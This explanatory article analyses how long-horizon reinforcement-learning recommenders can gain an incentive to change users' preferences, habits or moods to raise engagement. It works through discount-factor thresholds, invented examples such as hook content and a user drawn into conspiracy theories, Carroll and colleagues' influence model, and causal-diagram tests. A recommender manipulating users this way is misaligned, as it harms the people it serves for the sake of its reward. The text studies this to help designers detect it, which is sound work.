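# Reinforcement learning for long-horizon recommendation and the incentive to influence users

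## How sequential recommendation differs from one-shot recommendation

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. Such systems order the posts in a social-media feed, suggest the next video or song, and pick related products in an online shop. Most learn from engagement, which is measured use of the platform, such as clicks, watch time, purchases and return visits. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems in which a system acts repeatedly and each action changes the conditions for the next. A platform can use it to train a recommender on what a person does over weeks, whereas older methods use only the response to the next item.

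People's tastes, habits and opinions may change in response to what they see. If they do, a recommender that optimizes for long-term engagement can increase later engagement by changing the user now. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences in order to increase later engagement. Recommenders that optimize only the present choice are a useful starting point for explaining how this becomes possible.

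### One choice at a time

One-shot recommendation is the simplest kind. The recommender uses past records to estimate how likely a user is to click on each candidate item, or how many minutes the user will watch, and shows the item with the highest estimate. It does not take into account how that choice affects later interactions with the user.

A one-shot recommender has poor estimates for items it has rarely shown, so it keeps not showing them. The contextual bandit fixes this. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) develops a version for Yahoo's front page. In each trial, the algorithm receives a description of the user and the available articles, picks one article, and records a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It learns nothing about the articles it didn't pick, so it has to spend some of its choices on exploration,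 showing articles whose appeal is still uncertain. The simplest rule shows a random article a small fraction of the time and otherwise shows the one with the highest estimated click rate. The paper's own rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate and picks the article with the highest total. On a Yahoo data set of more than 33 million events, this rule got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

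Li and colleagues aim to maximise clicks "in the long run", which here means the total over many separate trials. That total is largest when the system picks the most clickable article in each trial, considered on its own. A bandit will give up a click today to learn about an article, but it has no reason to give one up to influence a reader. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, object that bandit methods assume users' interests stay fixed or change smoothly, which they think is wrong for someone scrolling an endless feed.

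### Recommendation as a series of decisions

The sequential approach goes back to the early 2000s. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013) argue that recommending is a decision problem, and that predicting what the user will pick next is only part of it. In their example, an electronics shop can suggest a video recorder, which the customer will buy with probability 0.6, or a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5. A system that only predicts the next purchase would suggest the recorder. But camera owners come back for accessories and recorder owners do not, so the shop may earn more over time by suggesting the camera.

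The formal tool for such reasoning is the Markov decision process. It has five parts.

- The state describes the situation at a given step. Shani and colleagues use the customer's last few selections, between one and five of them. Zou and colleagues, who designed a recommender for product feeds, use the whole browsing sequence: each item, the user's response to it and the time spent on it.
- The action is the item, or the page of items, that the system recommends.
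- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The reward is the number that training is meant to increase: profit in the shop, or in the feed a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling depth and how soon the user comes back.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward with each further step into the future.

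A policy is the rule by which the recommender chooses an action in each state. A long-horizon recommender is one whose training searches for the policy that maximises

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward at the present step, r₂ the reward at the next, and E the average over everything left to chance. With γ = 0 every term after the first disappears, and what remains is a myopic recommender. The two kinds can be identical in every other respect. For the experiments in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), the researchers trained both with the same code and changed γ from 0 to 0.99.

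The same objective also yields a score for a single recommendation. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. Q-learning estimates these values from experience: after each step it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the observed reward plus γ times its best current estimate for the next state. The system then recommends the item with the highest Q.

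Long-horizon recommendation differs from one-shot recommendation only in the second term. The next state comes after the user has seen the item, so it includes whatever the item did to her. V(s′) is lower if the item bored her and higher if it started a habit. The long-horizon score includes these effects, which the one-shot score leaves out, so the system can have an incentive to change people without anyone programming one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that changes in users' preferences are part of the environment's dynamics, which a system has to model, at least implicitly, to maximise its reward.

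The model can stay implicit because a recommender has no direct access to preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* (2016) models this gap by treating recorded actions as evidence about a hidden state, over which the system keeps a probability distribution. Most systems treat the record itself as the state. Training can still reward such a system for influencing users, because the system only has to learn that certain sequences of recommendations tend to precede more engagement. It doesn't need to represent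 what changed in the person.

### One user, three recommendations

Suppose Maria opens a video app that will give her three recommendations. The app can recommend cooking videos, which she watches for 6 minutes each, or episodes of a true-crime series. She would watch the first episode for only 4 minutes, but people who have started the series watch each later episode for 9. The reward is the number of minutes watched.

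| Approach | First | Second | Third | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | cooking, 6 | cooking, 6 | cooking, 6 | 18 |
| Contextual bandit that happens to explore at the second choice | cooking, 6 | episode one, 4 | episode two, 9 | 19 |
| Long-horizon | episode one, 4 | episode two, 9 | episode three, 9 | 22 |

The one-shot recommender never starts the series, because it always predicts 6 minutes for a cooking video and only 4 for episode one. The bandit shows episode one by chance, while exploring. By the third choice, Maria's record shows that she has begun the series, so the bandit predicts 9 minutes for episode two, based on the behaviour of similar users, and shows it. The bandit benefits from the change in Maria but doesn't credit the earlier choice that produced it. It still estimates 4 minutes for episode one, so the next user like Maria will get cooking videos unless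 the bandit happens to explore the series again.

The long-horizon recommender does give that credit. With γ = 0.9, the value of opening with episode one is 4 + 0.9 × (9 + 0.9 × 9), or 19.39. The value of opening with a cooking video is 6 + 0.9 × (4 + 0.9 × 9), or 16.89, because the best continuation is to start the series one step late. Opening with episode one loses two minutes at the first step but gains more than two minutes later. If the later gain were small enough, or few enough steps were left, opening with the cooking video would have the higher value.

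We cannot tell from the numbers 4, 9 and 9 whether the system has helped Maria. The numbers would be the same whether she had found a series she loves or picked up a habit she would have declined if anyone had asked her.

### How far ahead is far?

The discount factor γ sets the horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards receive significant weight. The horizon is commonly approximated as 1/(1−γ) steps.

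| γ | Approximate horizon in steps | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, offer a more intuitive reading of discounting. If a user stays with the service from one day to the next with probability γ and otherwise leaves for good, the undiscounted rewards up to the user's departure have the same average total as rewards discounted by γ forever. With γ = 0.99, the user stays for about 100 days on average.

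That reading is in days because Maystre and colleagues, who built a podcast recommender at Spotify, defined one step as one day. Other designers choose other units, and γ means little without the unit. In *RecoMind* (2025), a step is a single item and the sequence ends when the user exits the platform, so "long-term" engagement covers only one session. A hundred steps may be one evening of short videos or more than three months of listening. Maystre and colleagues note that two earlier systems, with one recommendation per step, used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, which correspond in the table to a horizon of two to ten recommendations. Such a system could gain little, if any, reward from a change in a user's outlook that takes weeks to develop.

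### What a click leaves out

Platforms have commercial reasons to look beyond the next recommendation. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) splits a month's return from a user into reward per recommendation, recommendations per session, and sessions per month. A system that optimizes only immediate reward raises the first and may lower the other two, a loss its objective doesn't measure.

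Repeated exposure to similar content bores users, which is why Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, prefer long-horizon training to one-shot fixes that diversify a single list. Zou and colleagues observe that users shown redundant or uninteresting items may leave, so their reward counts scrolling depth and the time between visits as well as clicks. Clickbait gets clicks, but users regret them and lose trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Even without deception, the item people are most likely to try can be the wrong one to recommend. Maystre and colleagues found that the podcasts a listener is most likely to sample are often not the ones they will stick with.

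A longer horizon can be better for users than a short one because it corrects for harms that eventually reduce engagement, though not for harms that leave engagement unchanged or increase it.

### Late rewards and old logs

Training on distant rewards is hard, which affects how much a real system could learn about changing its users. If a listener is still following a podcast after sixty days, the credit might belong to the recommendation that introduced the show, to later ones that brought it back to the screen, or to a playlist heard the week before. Working out which of these deserves credit is called the credit-assignment problem. The signal is also faint. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. To address this, they modeled the growth of a listener's habit with each show separately,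 which in illustrative offline experiments reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method.

A platform also can't let an untrained system learn by trial and error on its customers, so learning usually starts from logs of what an older policy recommended and how users responded. If that policy never showed a certain item to a certain kind of user, the logs contain no evidence about the result. Maystre and colleagues therefore assume that the older policy had some chance of picking every item in every state. They estimate the value of departing from it once and then returning to it, and in each state they choose the departure with the highest value. In theory, this never lowers the expected total reward, and repeating it would lead to the optimal policy. They make only one such update, so a recommendation gets credit for changing a user only to the extent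 that the old policy would have followed up on the change. For example, Maria's first episode appears worthless if the old system never showed anyone the second.

Q-learning with neural networks on a fixed log can become unstable, because the network trains on its own estimates and no new experience corrects the errors. Zou and colleagues addressed this by adding a second network that simulates users. This stabilizes the learning but makes the result depend on how well the simulated users match real ones.

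Some logs may contain no delayed effects to learn. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) varied the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.99 on benchmark sets of user reviews and found that cumulative reward fell gradually as future rewards gained weight. The paper suggests that delayed effects may barely exist in those data. Its experiments used only review data, so how people respond to a feed remains an open question. Still, the result means that a high discount factor alone doesn't prove that a system has learned to exploit delayed effects. Shani and colleagues had already noted that historical data are of limited use for testing, because a recommender that aims at long-run value will score worse than a plain predictor when the test is to guess what past customers bought.

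### Labels that mislead

Unsurprisingly, given these difficulties, much work called reinforcement learning considers only the user's current response. The main recent example is generative recommenders, which use a language model to produce the code of the next item. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard stage in training them. In the common set-up it studies, the model proposes sixteen candidates. If one matches the user's next logged item, it earns a reward of 1 and the others receive small penalties. If none matches, they all receive zero. The reward does not depend on anything the user does afterwards, so in the sense that matters here this is still one-shot recommendation, with a different training algorithm.

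Maystre and colleagues describe work that uses reinforcement learning to fill a single page one slot at a time, so the "future" is only the remaining slots on that page. *Selecting User Histories to Generate LLM Users for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) applies policy gradients, a standard reinforcement-learning technique, to a contextual bandit, in which each choice is treated as independent of the others.

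A recommender can also look myopic while optimizing over a long horizon, which is harder to spot. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts, for each candidate video, how long the whole session will last if the user sees it now, and then shows the video with the highest prediction. They cite YouTube's 2016 system as an example. Although the system makes one greedy choice at a time, session length depends on everything that happens after the choice, including the system's own later recommendations. Each time the platform retrains the predictor on fresh logs and redeploys it, this amounts to one step of a reinforcement-learning procedure. With accurate enough predictions, these steps converge on the long-horizon optimum. Practice may fall short of this because the predictions are hard to get right, the world changes between rounds, and platforms filter and reorder the output.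 When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had studied how much these factors weaken the effect. They suggest judging such a system's horizon by the metric in its objective that covers the longest period, which is a better guide than the name of the algorithm.

### Influence and the incentive to influence

Every recommender influences its users. Shani and colleagues built this into their model by assuming that recommending an item multiplies the probability of its purchase by some constant greater than 1. Even a recommender that picked items at random would introduce people to music and arguments they would not otherwise have encountered, and some of those people's tastes would change as a result. But it would have no incentive to change them, because it would have no objective.

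Carroll and colleagues precisely distinguish influence from an incentive for influence. Their baseline is how a person's preferences would develop if the system did nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any of the ways their preferences could develop more or less likely than in that baseline. The objective that designers choose creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

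Their definition is deliberately broad and covers some myopic systems too. In their clickbait example, a recommender with a horizon of one step always serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it, and the user becomes disillusioned. The definition counts this as an incentive because the best policy changes the user, even though the disillusionment is a side effect that brings the system no reward. Long-horizon training adds the case in which changing the user increases the system's reward, as with Maria. The worry about user tampering concerns incentives in this narrower sense.

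An incentive in the narrower sense leads to harm only if the system learns from its data which change in users increases its reward, and users would object to that change. Maystre and colleagues designed their podcast recommender around the hypothesis that good recommendations help listeners form lasting habits with particular shows. Their system is meant to increase its reward by changing what people listen to, and many listeners may welcome that change.

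## Theory: when changing the user first pays off later

Maria's true-crime series was an easy case because one episode was certain to hook her and the platform regained the lost minutes at the next step. More often, a recommendation has only some chance of changing a person, and the platform gives up engagement each time it tries. Whether trying increases total engagement depends on how much each attempt gives up, how much a success later adds, how likely success is, and how long the horizon is.

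### An illustration: casual and habitual users

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click and can show two kinds of content. Matched content fits the tastes a user already has. Hook content, such as a stream of outrage clips, appeals to few people at first, but some of them get into the habit of watching it. The table gives the probability of a click.

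| User | Matched content | Hook content |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.4 | 0.1, and the user becomes habitual with probability p |
| Habitual | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A habitual user stays habitual for good.

A myopic recommender compares only the two numbers in the row for the user's current state. It always shows a casual user matched content, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. If the user picks up the habit some other way, such as from a friend's link or another app, the recommender compares 0.6 with 0.4 and shows hook content from then on. It exploits an existing habit but never gives up immediate clicks to create one.

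For a long-horizon recommender, start from the policy of showing a casual user matched content forever, and see whether a single showing of hook content would improve on it. The showing costs 0.3 expected clicks now. With probability p the user is habitual from the next step on, and every later step is then worth 0.2 more. A gain of 0.2 at each step from the next one onwards has a discounted total of 0.2γ/(1−γ), so the showing pays if

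p · 0.2γ/(1−γ) > 0.3

Multiplying both sides by (1−γ) and collecting the terms in γ gives γ(0.3 + 0.2p) > 0.3, or

γ > 3/(3 + 2p)

If the attempt fails, the user is still casual and the recommender faces the same choice again. So above the threshold, the optimal policy is to keep showing hook content until the habit forms, and below it, the optimal policy is never to show it.

| p | Average showings until the habit forms | Threshold for γ | Horizon in steps | Discounted clicks at γ = 0.99, hook content first |
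|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 59.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9375 | 16 | 55.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 0.993 | 151 | 34.9 |

At γ = 0.99, always showing matched content yields 40 discounted clicks. Hook content yields far more in the first two rows but fewer in the third, because the habit takes so long to form that the later clicks are heavily discounted.

The horizon in the fourth column is always 1 + 1.5/p, because forming the habit takes 1/p showings on average, each showing loses 0.3, and a habitual user makes up 0.3 in 1.5 steps. For any loss c per attempt and gain g per later step, the same derivation gives a threshold of c/(c + pg) and a horizon of 1 + c/(pg). Doubling the gain therefore lowers the threshold as much as doubling the chance of success.

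The formula also gives the minimum strength of influence that would make hook content worth showing at a given discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the content must convert at least one casual user in six per showing. With γ = 0.99, about one in sixty-six is enough. A recommender with a longer horizon can therefore benefit from weaker effects on users. Studies of how strongly real recommendations change people are discussed later.

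### Weak effects are also hard to learn

The threshold determines when the best policy involves changing the user, but a system still has to find that policy in training, and the cases that need a long horizon are the hardest to learn. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that immediate rewards may outweigh long-term planning when changes in a user's hidden state are small and noisy. With p = 0.01, a system that tries hook content once sees a fall in clicks and, 99 times in 100, no other effect. Mazoure and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning methods need more interactions as the horizon of the problem grows.

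Neither obstacle is permanent. *Explicit User Manipulation* considers the long-horizon problem solvable. One remedy it describes is to let the system choose how many times to repeat an action. In the illustration, ten showings in a row at p = 0.01 convert nearly 10% of casual users, which is much easier to detect than the 1% converted by a single showing.

Mazoure and colleagues train the recommender on single sessions but add a bonus at the end of each one, based on a separate estimate of the user's long-term behaviour, such as sessions per month. Without the bonus, the recommender learns to make each session succeed but doesn't make "discovery" recommendations, whose benefit comes in later sessions. The bonus is meant to capture how the policy has shifted the user. If habitual users return more often, a session that produced a habit would also end with a larger bonus. Like the session-length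 predictor in the last section, such a system has a longer horizon than it appears to have.

### Rewards that change with the user

The illustration treats the user as a source of clicks. Carroll and colleagues developed a more general model, in which the user's own evaluations can change and the system can influence them. They call it a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has states S and actions A like the ordinary version, plus a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function

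T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state. In place of a single reward function there is one for each cognitive state: R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in cognitive state θ evaluates a step from s to s′ by way of action a.

The casual and habitual users fit this form, with a single external state and two cognitive states. The model also allows a person in one cognitive state to evaluate steps that happen in another. A casual user may have firm views about what the app should show her if she became a habitual user, even though those views produce no clicks.

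A recommender trained on engagement never receives such views, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Over a horizon of H steps it maximises

E[ R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ]

with H terms, each evaluated by the cognitive state of its own step. Carroll and colleagues call this sum the real-time reward. It is one of eight objectives that they compare, and the others let different versions of the person do the evaluating. Only the current θ matters to the real-time reward, so adding θ to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard reinforcement learning can solve.

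In this notation, the baseline in their definition of influence is an inaction policy, π_noop. The distribution it produces over the sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, … is the natural reward evolution, and a policy π influences the user if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

An incentive to change the user exists only if every optimal policy changes her. There is no incentive at exactly γ = 3/(3 + 2p), because showing matched content forever is also optimal and does not change the casual user.

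The inaction policy is hard to choose because a feed has to show something. In their own news example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, since a site that ranks by upvotes would probably show that by default, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice changes what counts as influence. If inaction in the illustration means matched content, a casual user naturally stays casual, and any policy that ever shows her hook content influences her. If it means a random mix of matched and hook content, some users form the habit naturally, so showing only matched content also counts as influence because it makes the habit less likely. The definition gives a precise answer once someone has chosen the inaction policy, but it doesn't determine which one to choose.

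### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a user called Bob starts in a natural state in which he dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The main text gives a reward of −100 for the first showing and +100 for each later one. The full payoffs appear in the appendix, in a story about an AI personal trainer that the paper describes as mathematically identical.

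| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Over H steps, showing conspiracies throughout earns −100 + 100(H−1), while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon H | Conspiracies throughout | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing the user yields more total reward than doing nothing at every horizon longer than two steps. A table in the paper's appendix puts the switch at two steps for Bob and three for the trainer, but with these rewards it should be three for both. The formula from the illustration gives the same answer. Compared with doing nothing, the first showing yields 110 less reward and each later one yields 90 more, so with discounting the threshold is γ = 110/200 = 0.55, which corresponds to a horizon of about 2.2 steps.

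One could object that the result depends on invented numbers. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, natural Bob should rate the first showing at −10,000 or worse, and lower still as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets natural Bob set his ratings strategically to stop the system from changing him. Influenced Bob could do the same in the other direction, and each would keep making his ratings more extreme to outweigh the other's. The reply is fair, but it shows how much the result depends on adding the ratings of two different Bobs as if they shared a scale. A recommender that maximizes engagement can always add up clicks, because each counts as 1 whoever makes it, but the total may not measure anything good for Bob.

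Another example in the appendix is more troubling, because both versions of the person prefer that the system do nothing. In the original state, the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, the person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Because the changed person rates everything higher, the real-time reward favours changing the person and keeping them changed at every step except the last. Similarly, a feed might have a user who clicks more on everything when she is anxious or lonely. A recommender could increase its reward by making her anxious or lonely, even if the content suited her no better.

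### A general result, and what it leaves out

Carroll and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a whole class of cases. Their Theorem 1 makes the following assumptions.

- The model is finite, and the user has exactly two cognitive states, the original and the changed one.
- Every transition is deterministic, so an action always has the same result.
- The user changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state that it can reach.
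- The change is irreversible.

Suppose some policy can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without ever causing it, and the difference is more than some positive ε. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, the real-time reward creates an incentive for influence, and all the optimal policies change the user.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action, takes that action, and then follows the better policy. The reward lost on the way is fixed, while the later advantage grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds the loss. In the illustration with p = 1, the average rewards per step are 0.6 and 0.4. Over H undiscounted steps, hook content gives a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6(H−1), compared with 0.4H, so it is ahead from the third step.

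The condition is weak. However large the initial loss and however small the later gain per recommendation, influencing the user increases total reward over a long enough horizon. But the theorem doesn't establish how long that horizon is, and it may be too long to matter in practice. If the recommender loses 0.3 clicks while forming a habit and then gains an extra 0.0001 clicks per recommendation, it needs more than 3,000 further recommendations to come out ahead. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a system trained on noisy logs may never find.

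The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the complexity of real users, who change gradually and partly by chance, pass through more than two states, and change even without a recommender. Even the examples above mostly fall outside the theorem, because the illustration has a random transition whenever p is less than 1, and Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops. Influence still increases long-term reward in both cases, but that follows from the direct calculation, not from the theorem.

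Irreversibility is the assumption that does the most work. Suppose that in the illustration a habitual user goes back to being casual with probability q at each step. The habit then lasts 1/q steps on average, and even with γ as close to 1 as one likes, a successful conversion is worth at most 0.2/q extra clicks. Hook content can pay only if

0.2p/q > 0.3

that is, if p is more than one and a half times q. With p = 0.01, the habit has to last more than 150 recommendations on average, or no horizon makes it worth creating. People who lose interest quickly are protected from this kind of influence in a way the theorem cannot show.

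### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about how a system's horizon affects its incentive to influence users. Some argued for keeping systems myopic to avoid such incentives, others gave examples of harmful influence with a horizon of one step, and others suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects, any of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

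A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Some changes, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or wearing down a conviction, take many steps. If a change takes N steps, a system with a horizon shorter than N cannot carry out the whole sequence in training, so it cannot be rewarded for it. Shortening the horizon below N removes that option, but it does not prevent influence that works in one step.

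More steps also give later gains more time to make up for the initial loss from influencing the user, as with both the habitual user and Bob. A one-step system could change Bob, since one showing is enough, but it would incur the loss of 100 without the later gains.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon brings delayed harm into the objective. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, the myopic recommender gains reward at once, but the disillusioned user gives less of it later. To use invented numbers, suppose a trusting user clicks clickbait with probability 0.7 and news with probability 0.5, and a disillusioned user clicks news with probability 0.2 from then on and clickbait even less. A myopic recommender serves clickbait because it gains 0.2 expected clicks now, and its objective leaves out the 0.3 it loses at every later step. With a discount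 factor γ, serving clickbait reduces total discounted clicks once 0.3γ/(1−γ) exceeds 0.2, which happens when γ rises above 0.4, so an effective horizon of less than two steps is enough to protect this user.

The optimal policy also depends on how the horizon ends. If training runs in episodes of fixed length, the policy serves news until the final step, then switches to clickbait because there is no later reward to lose. If the system instead always plans the same number of steps ahead, and that number is at least two, it never reaches a final step and always serves news. A recommender trained on separate sessions could also switch to clickbait whenever it can predict that the user is about to leave.

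These effects can follow one another as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence takes two steps, each with a reward of −10, and is followed by rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on. The alternative gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the system must stay on whichever course it starts. At a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. The totals for longer horizons are as follows.

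| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing the user is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. The influence resembles a craze that takes effort to start, does well for a while and then wears out the audience. They also built a contrived case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd, though they don't expect real systems to behave like that.

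A designer could in principle find a horizon that discourages a single kind of influence, but real platforms have to deal with several at once. Carroll and colleagues give the example that lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may give the system time to learn to make users addicted. They report that YouTube successfully tested the idea that clickbait harms long-term engagement, but consider it an open question whether today's recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

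With the invented numbers used here, the system gains from clickbait only when γ is below 0.4, and from hook content with p = 0.1 only when γ is above 0.9375. Any discount factor in between is safe because it avoids both. This safe range disappears if trust erodes slowly and habits form fast. If each showing of clickbait disillusions only one in ten trusting users, the system gains from clickbait until γ reaches about 0.87. If hook content converts every casual user at the first showing, the system gains from it once γ reaches 0.6. A system with a discount factor between 0.6 and 0.87 would then gain from both. Moving the discount factor out of that range in either direction would remove only one of these gains.

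## Theory: finding influence incentives with causal diagrams

The calculations for the habitual user and for Bob needed a number for every click, habit and change of mind. No platform has such numbers for all the ways its feed might change people. A causal influence diagram doesn't need them, because it records only which variables can affect which others. A designer can use it to check whether changing the user could affect the reward.

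### Nodes and arrows

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain the notation plainly in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A diagram consists of nodes, drawn in three shapes, and arrows between them. Following the arrows from any node never leads back to it.

- A square is a decision node, a choice that the system makes, such as which item to recommend.
- A diamond is a utility node, which stands for a reward. The system's goal is to maximise the expected sum of these nodes.
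- A circle is a chance node. It stands for anything else that matters, such as the record of what a user has clicked.

An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the variable at its tail may causally affect the one at its head. An arrow into a square means that the value of the variable at its tail is available to the system when it makes the decision. The policy can use only these values.

The designer makes a stronger assumption by leaving out an arrow than by drawing one. A missing arrow from X to Y rules out any direct effect of X on Y, whereas an arrow allows for an effect that may be zero.

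### Building the recommendation diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a basic Markov decision process. S₁ is the recorded state at the first step, A₁ the recommendation and R₁ the reward for it. The state might be a table of click counts, broken down by type of content and by period (the last hour, the last six hours, the last day). Their first diagram has the following arrows, and the pattern repeats at every step.

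| From | To | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A₁ | The recommender knows the user's record when it chooses. |
| S₁ and A₁ | S₂ | The next record depends on the present one and on the recommendation. |
| S₁ and S₂ | R₁ | The reward compares the two records, for example to see whether the user clicked. |

This version of the diagram is wrong about Alice and Bob, the two students with identical records. It gives the next record only two causes, the present record and the recommendation. If the students now get an article about federal politics, these causes are the same for both, so the diagram implies that they are equally likely to click. But Alice, who clicked earlier out of interest, is more likely to click now than Bob, who clicked because of his friends' photos. Something outside the record therefore affects the click, and the diagram needs a node for it.

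A more detailed record would not solve this. Data on how long each student looked at the photos might distinguish Alice from Bob, but other users would still have the same record for different reasons.

Kasirzadeh and Evans write the missing node as θᵀ, where T stands for the transition function. θ is enough here, because the node plays much the same role as the cognitive state in Carroll and colleagues' model. Adding the node also adds three arrows to the diagram.

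- θ₁ to S₂: what a user wants affects what she clicks.
- A₁ to θ₂: what a user sees may affect what she wants later.
- θ₁ to θ₂: what she wants later also depends on what she wants now.

No arrow runs from θ to a recommendation because the recommender has no access to θ. The arrow from A₁ to θ₂ indicates that a recommendation may change the user, based on the intuition that what people read can alter their interests, but Kasirzadeh and Evans don't model how this happens.

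They also draw a variant for platforms whose reward depends on something missing from the state, such as how long a reader spends on an article after clicking. It adds a node for the observed response and a second hidden variable that affects it. The arrows into and out of the original θ stay the same.

### The path test

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) supplies the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans apply to their diagram. It concerns the instrumental control incentive. A system has such an incentive on a variable X if its total reward would be different were it able to choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects. In symbols, under every optimal policy there is some action a for which

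E[ U with X as it would be under a ] ≠ E[ U ]

where U is the total reward and everything except X, and whatever X affects, follows from the action that the system really takes.

If hook content forms a habit with probability 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the best policy for the casual user in the earlier illustration is to show matched content forever, which earns 40 discounted clicks. To test for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the matched recommendation and its 0.4 expected clicks but let the user's habits develop as if he had just seen hook content. He then has a 1% chance of becoming habitual, which would be worth 19.8 extra clicks, so the expected total rises to about 40.2. Because the total changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's habits. It still does better to leave them alone, because actually showing hook content loses 0.3 expected clicks now and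 gains only about 0.2 later. An instrumental control incentive is a weaker condition than Carroll and colleagues' incentive for influence, which requires every optimal policy to change the user.

Whether a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X depends only on its arrows. It does if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The system must therefore be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect the reward. The Alignment Forum post *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather. He has no instrumental control incentive on the weather because his decisions don't affect it.

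A feed involves many decisions, so the test needs an adjustment. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) look at one decision at a time and assume that later decisions follow the system's expected policy.

In the recommendation diagram, the shortest path through the user's preferences is

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

The app recommends the first episode of the true-crime series to Maria (A₁). She now wants to know how the case ends (θ₂). When the app offers the second episode, she watches for 9 minutes, which goes into her record (S₃) and counts as reward for the second recommendation (R₂). Longer paths pass through θ₃, θ₄ and so on before they reach a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans, by contrast, regard paths that pass only through the record as the intended way to earn reward. In A₁ → S₂ → R₁, for example, the app offers something Maria already likes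 and she watches it.

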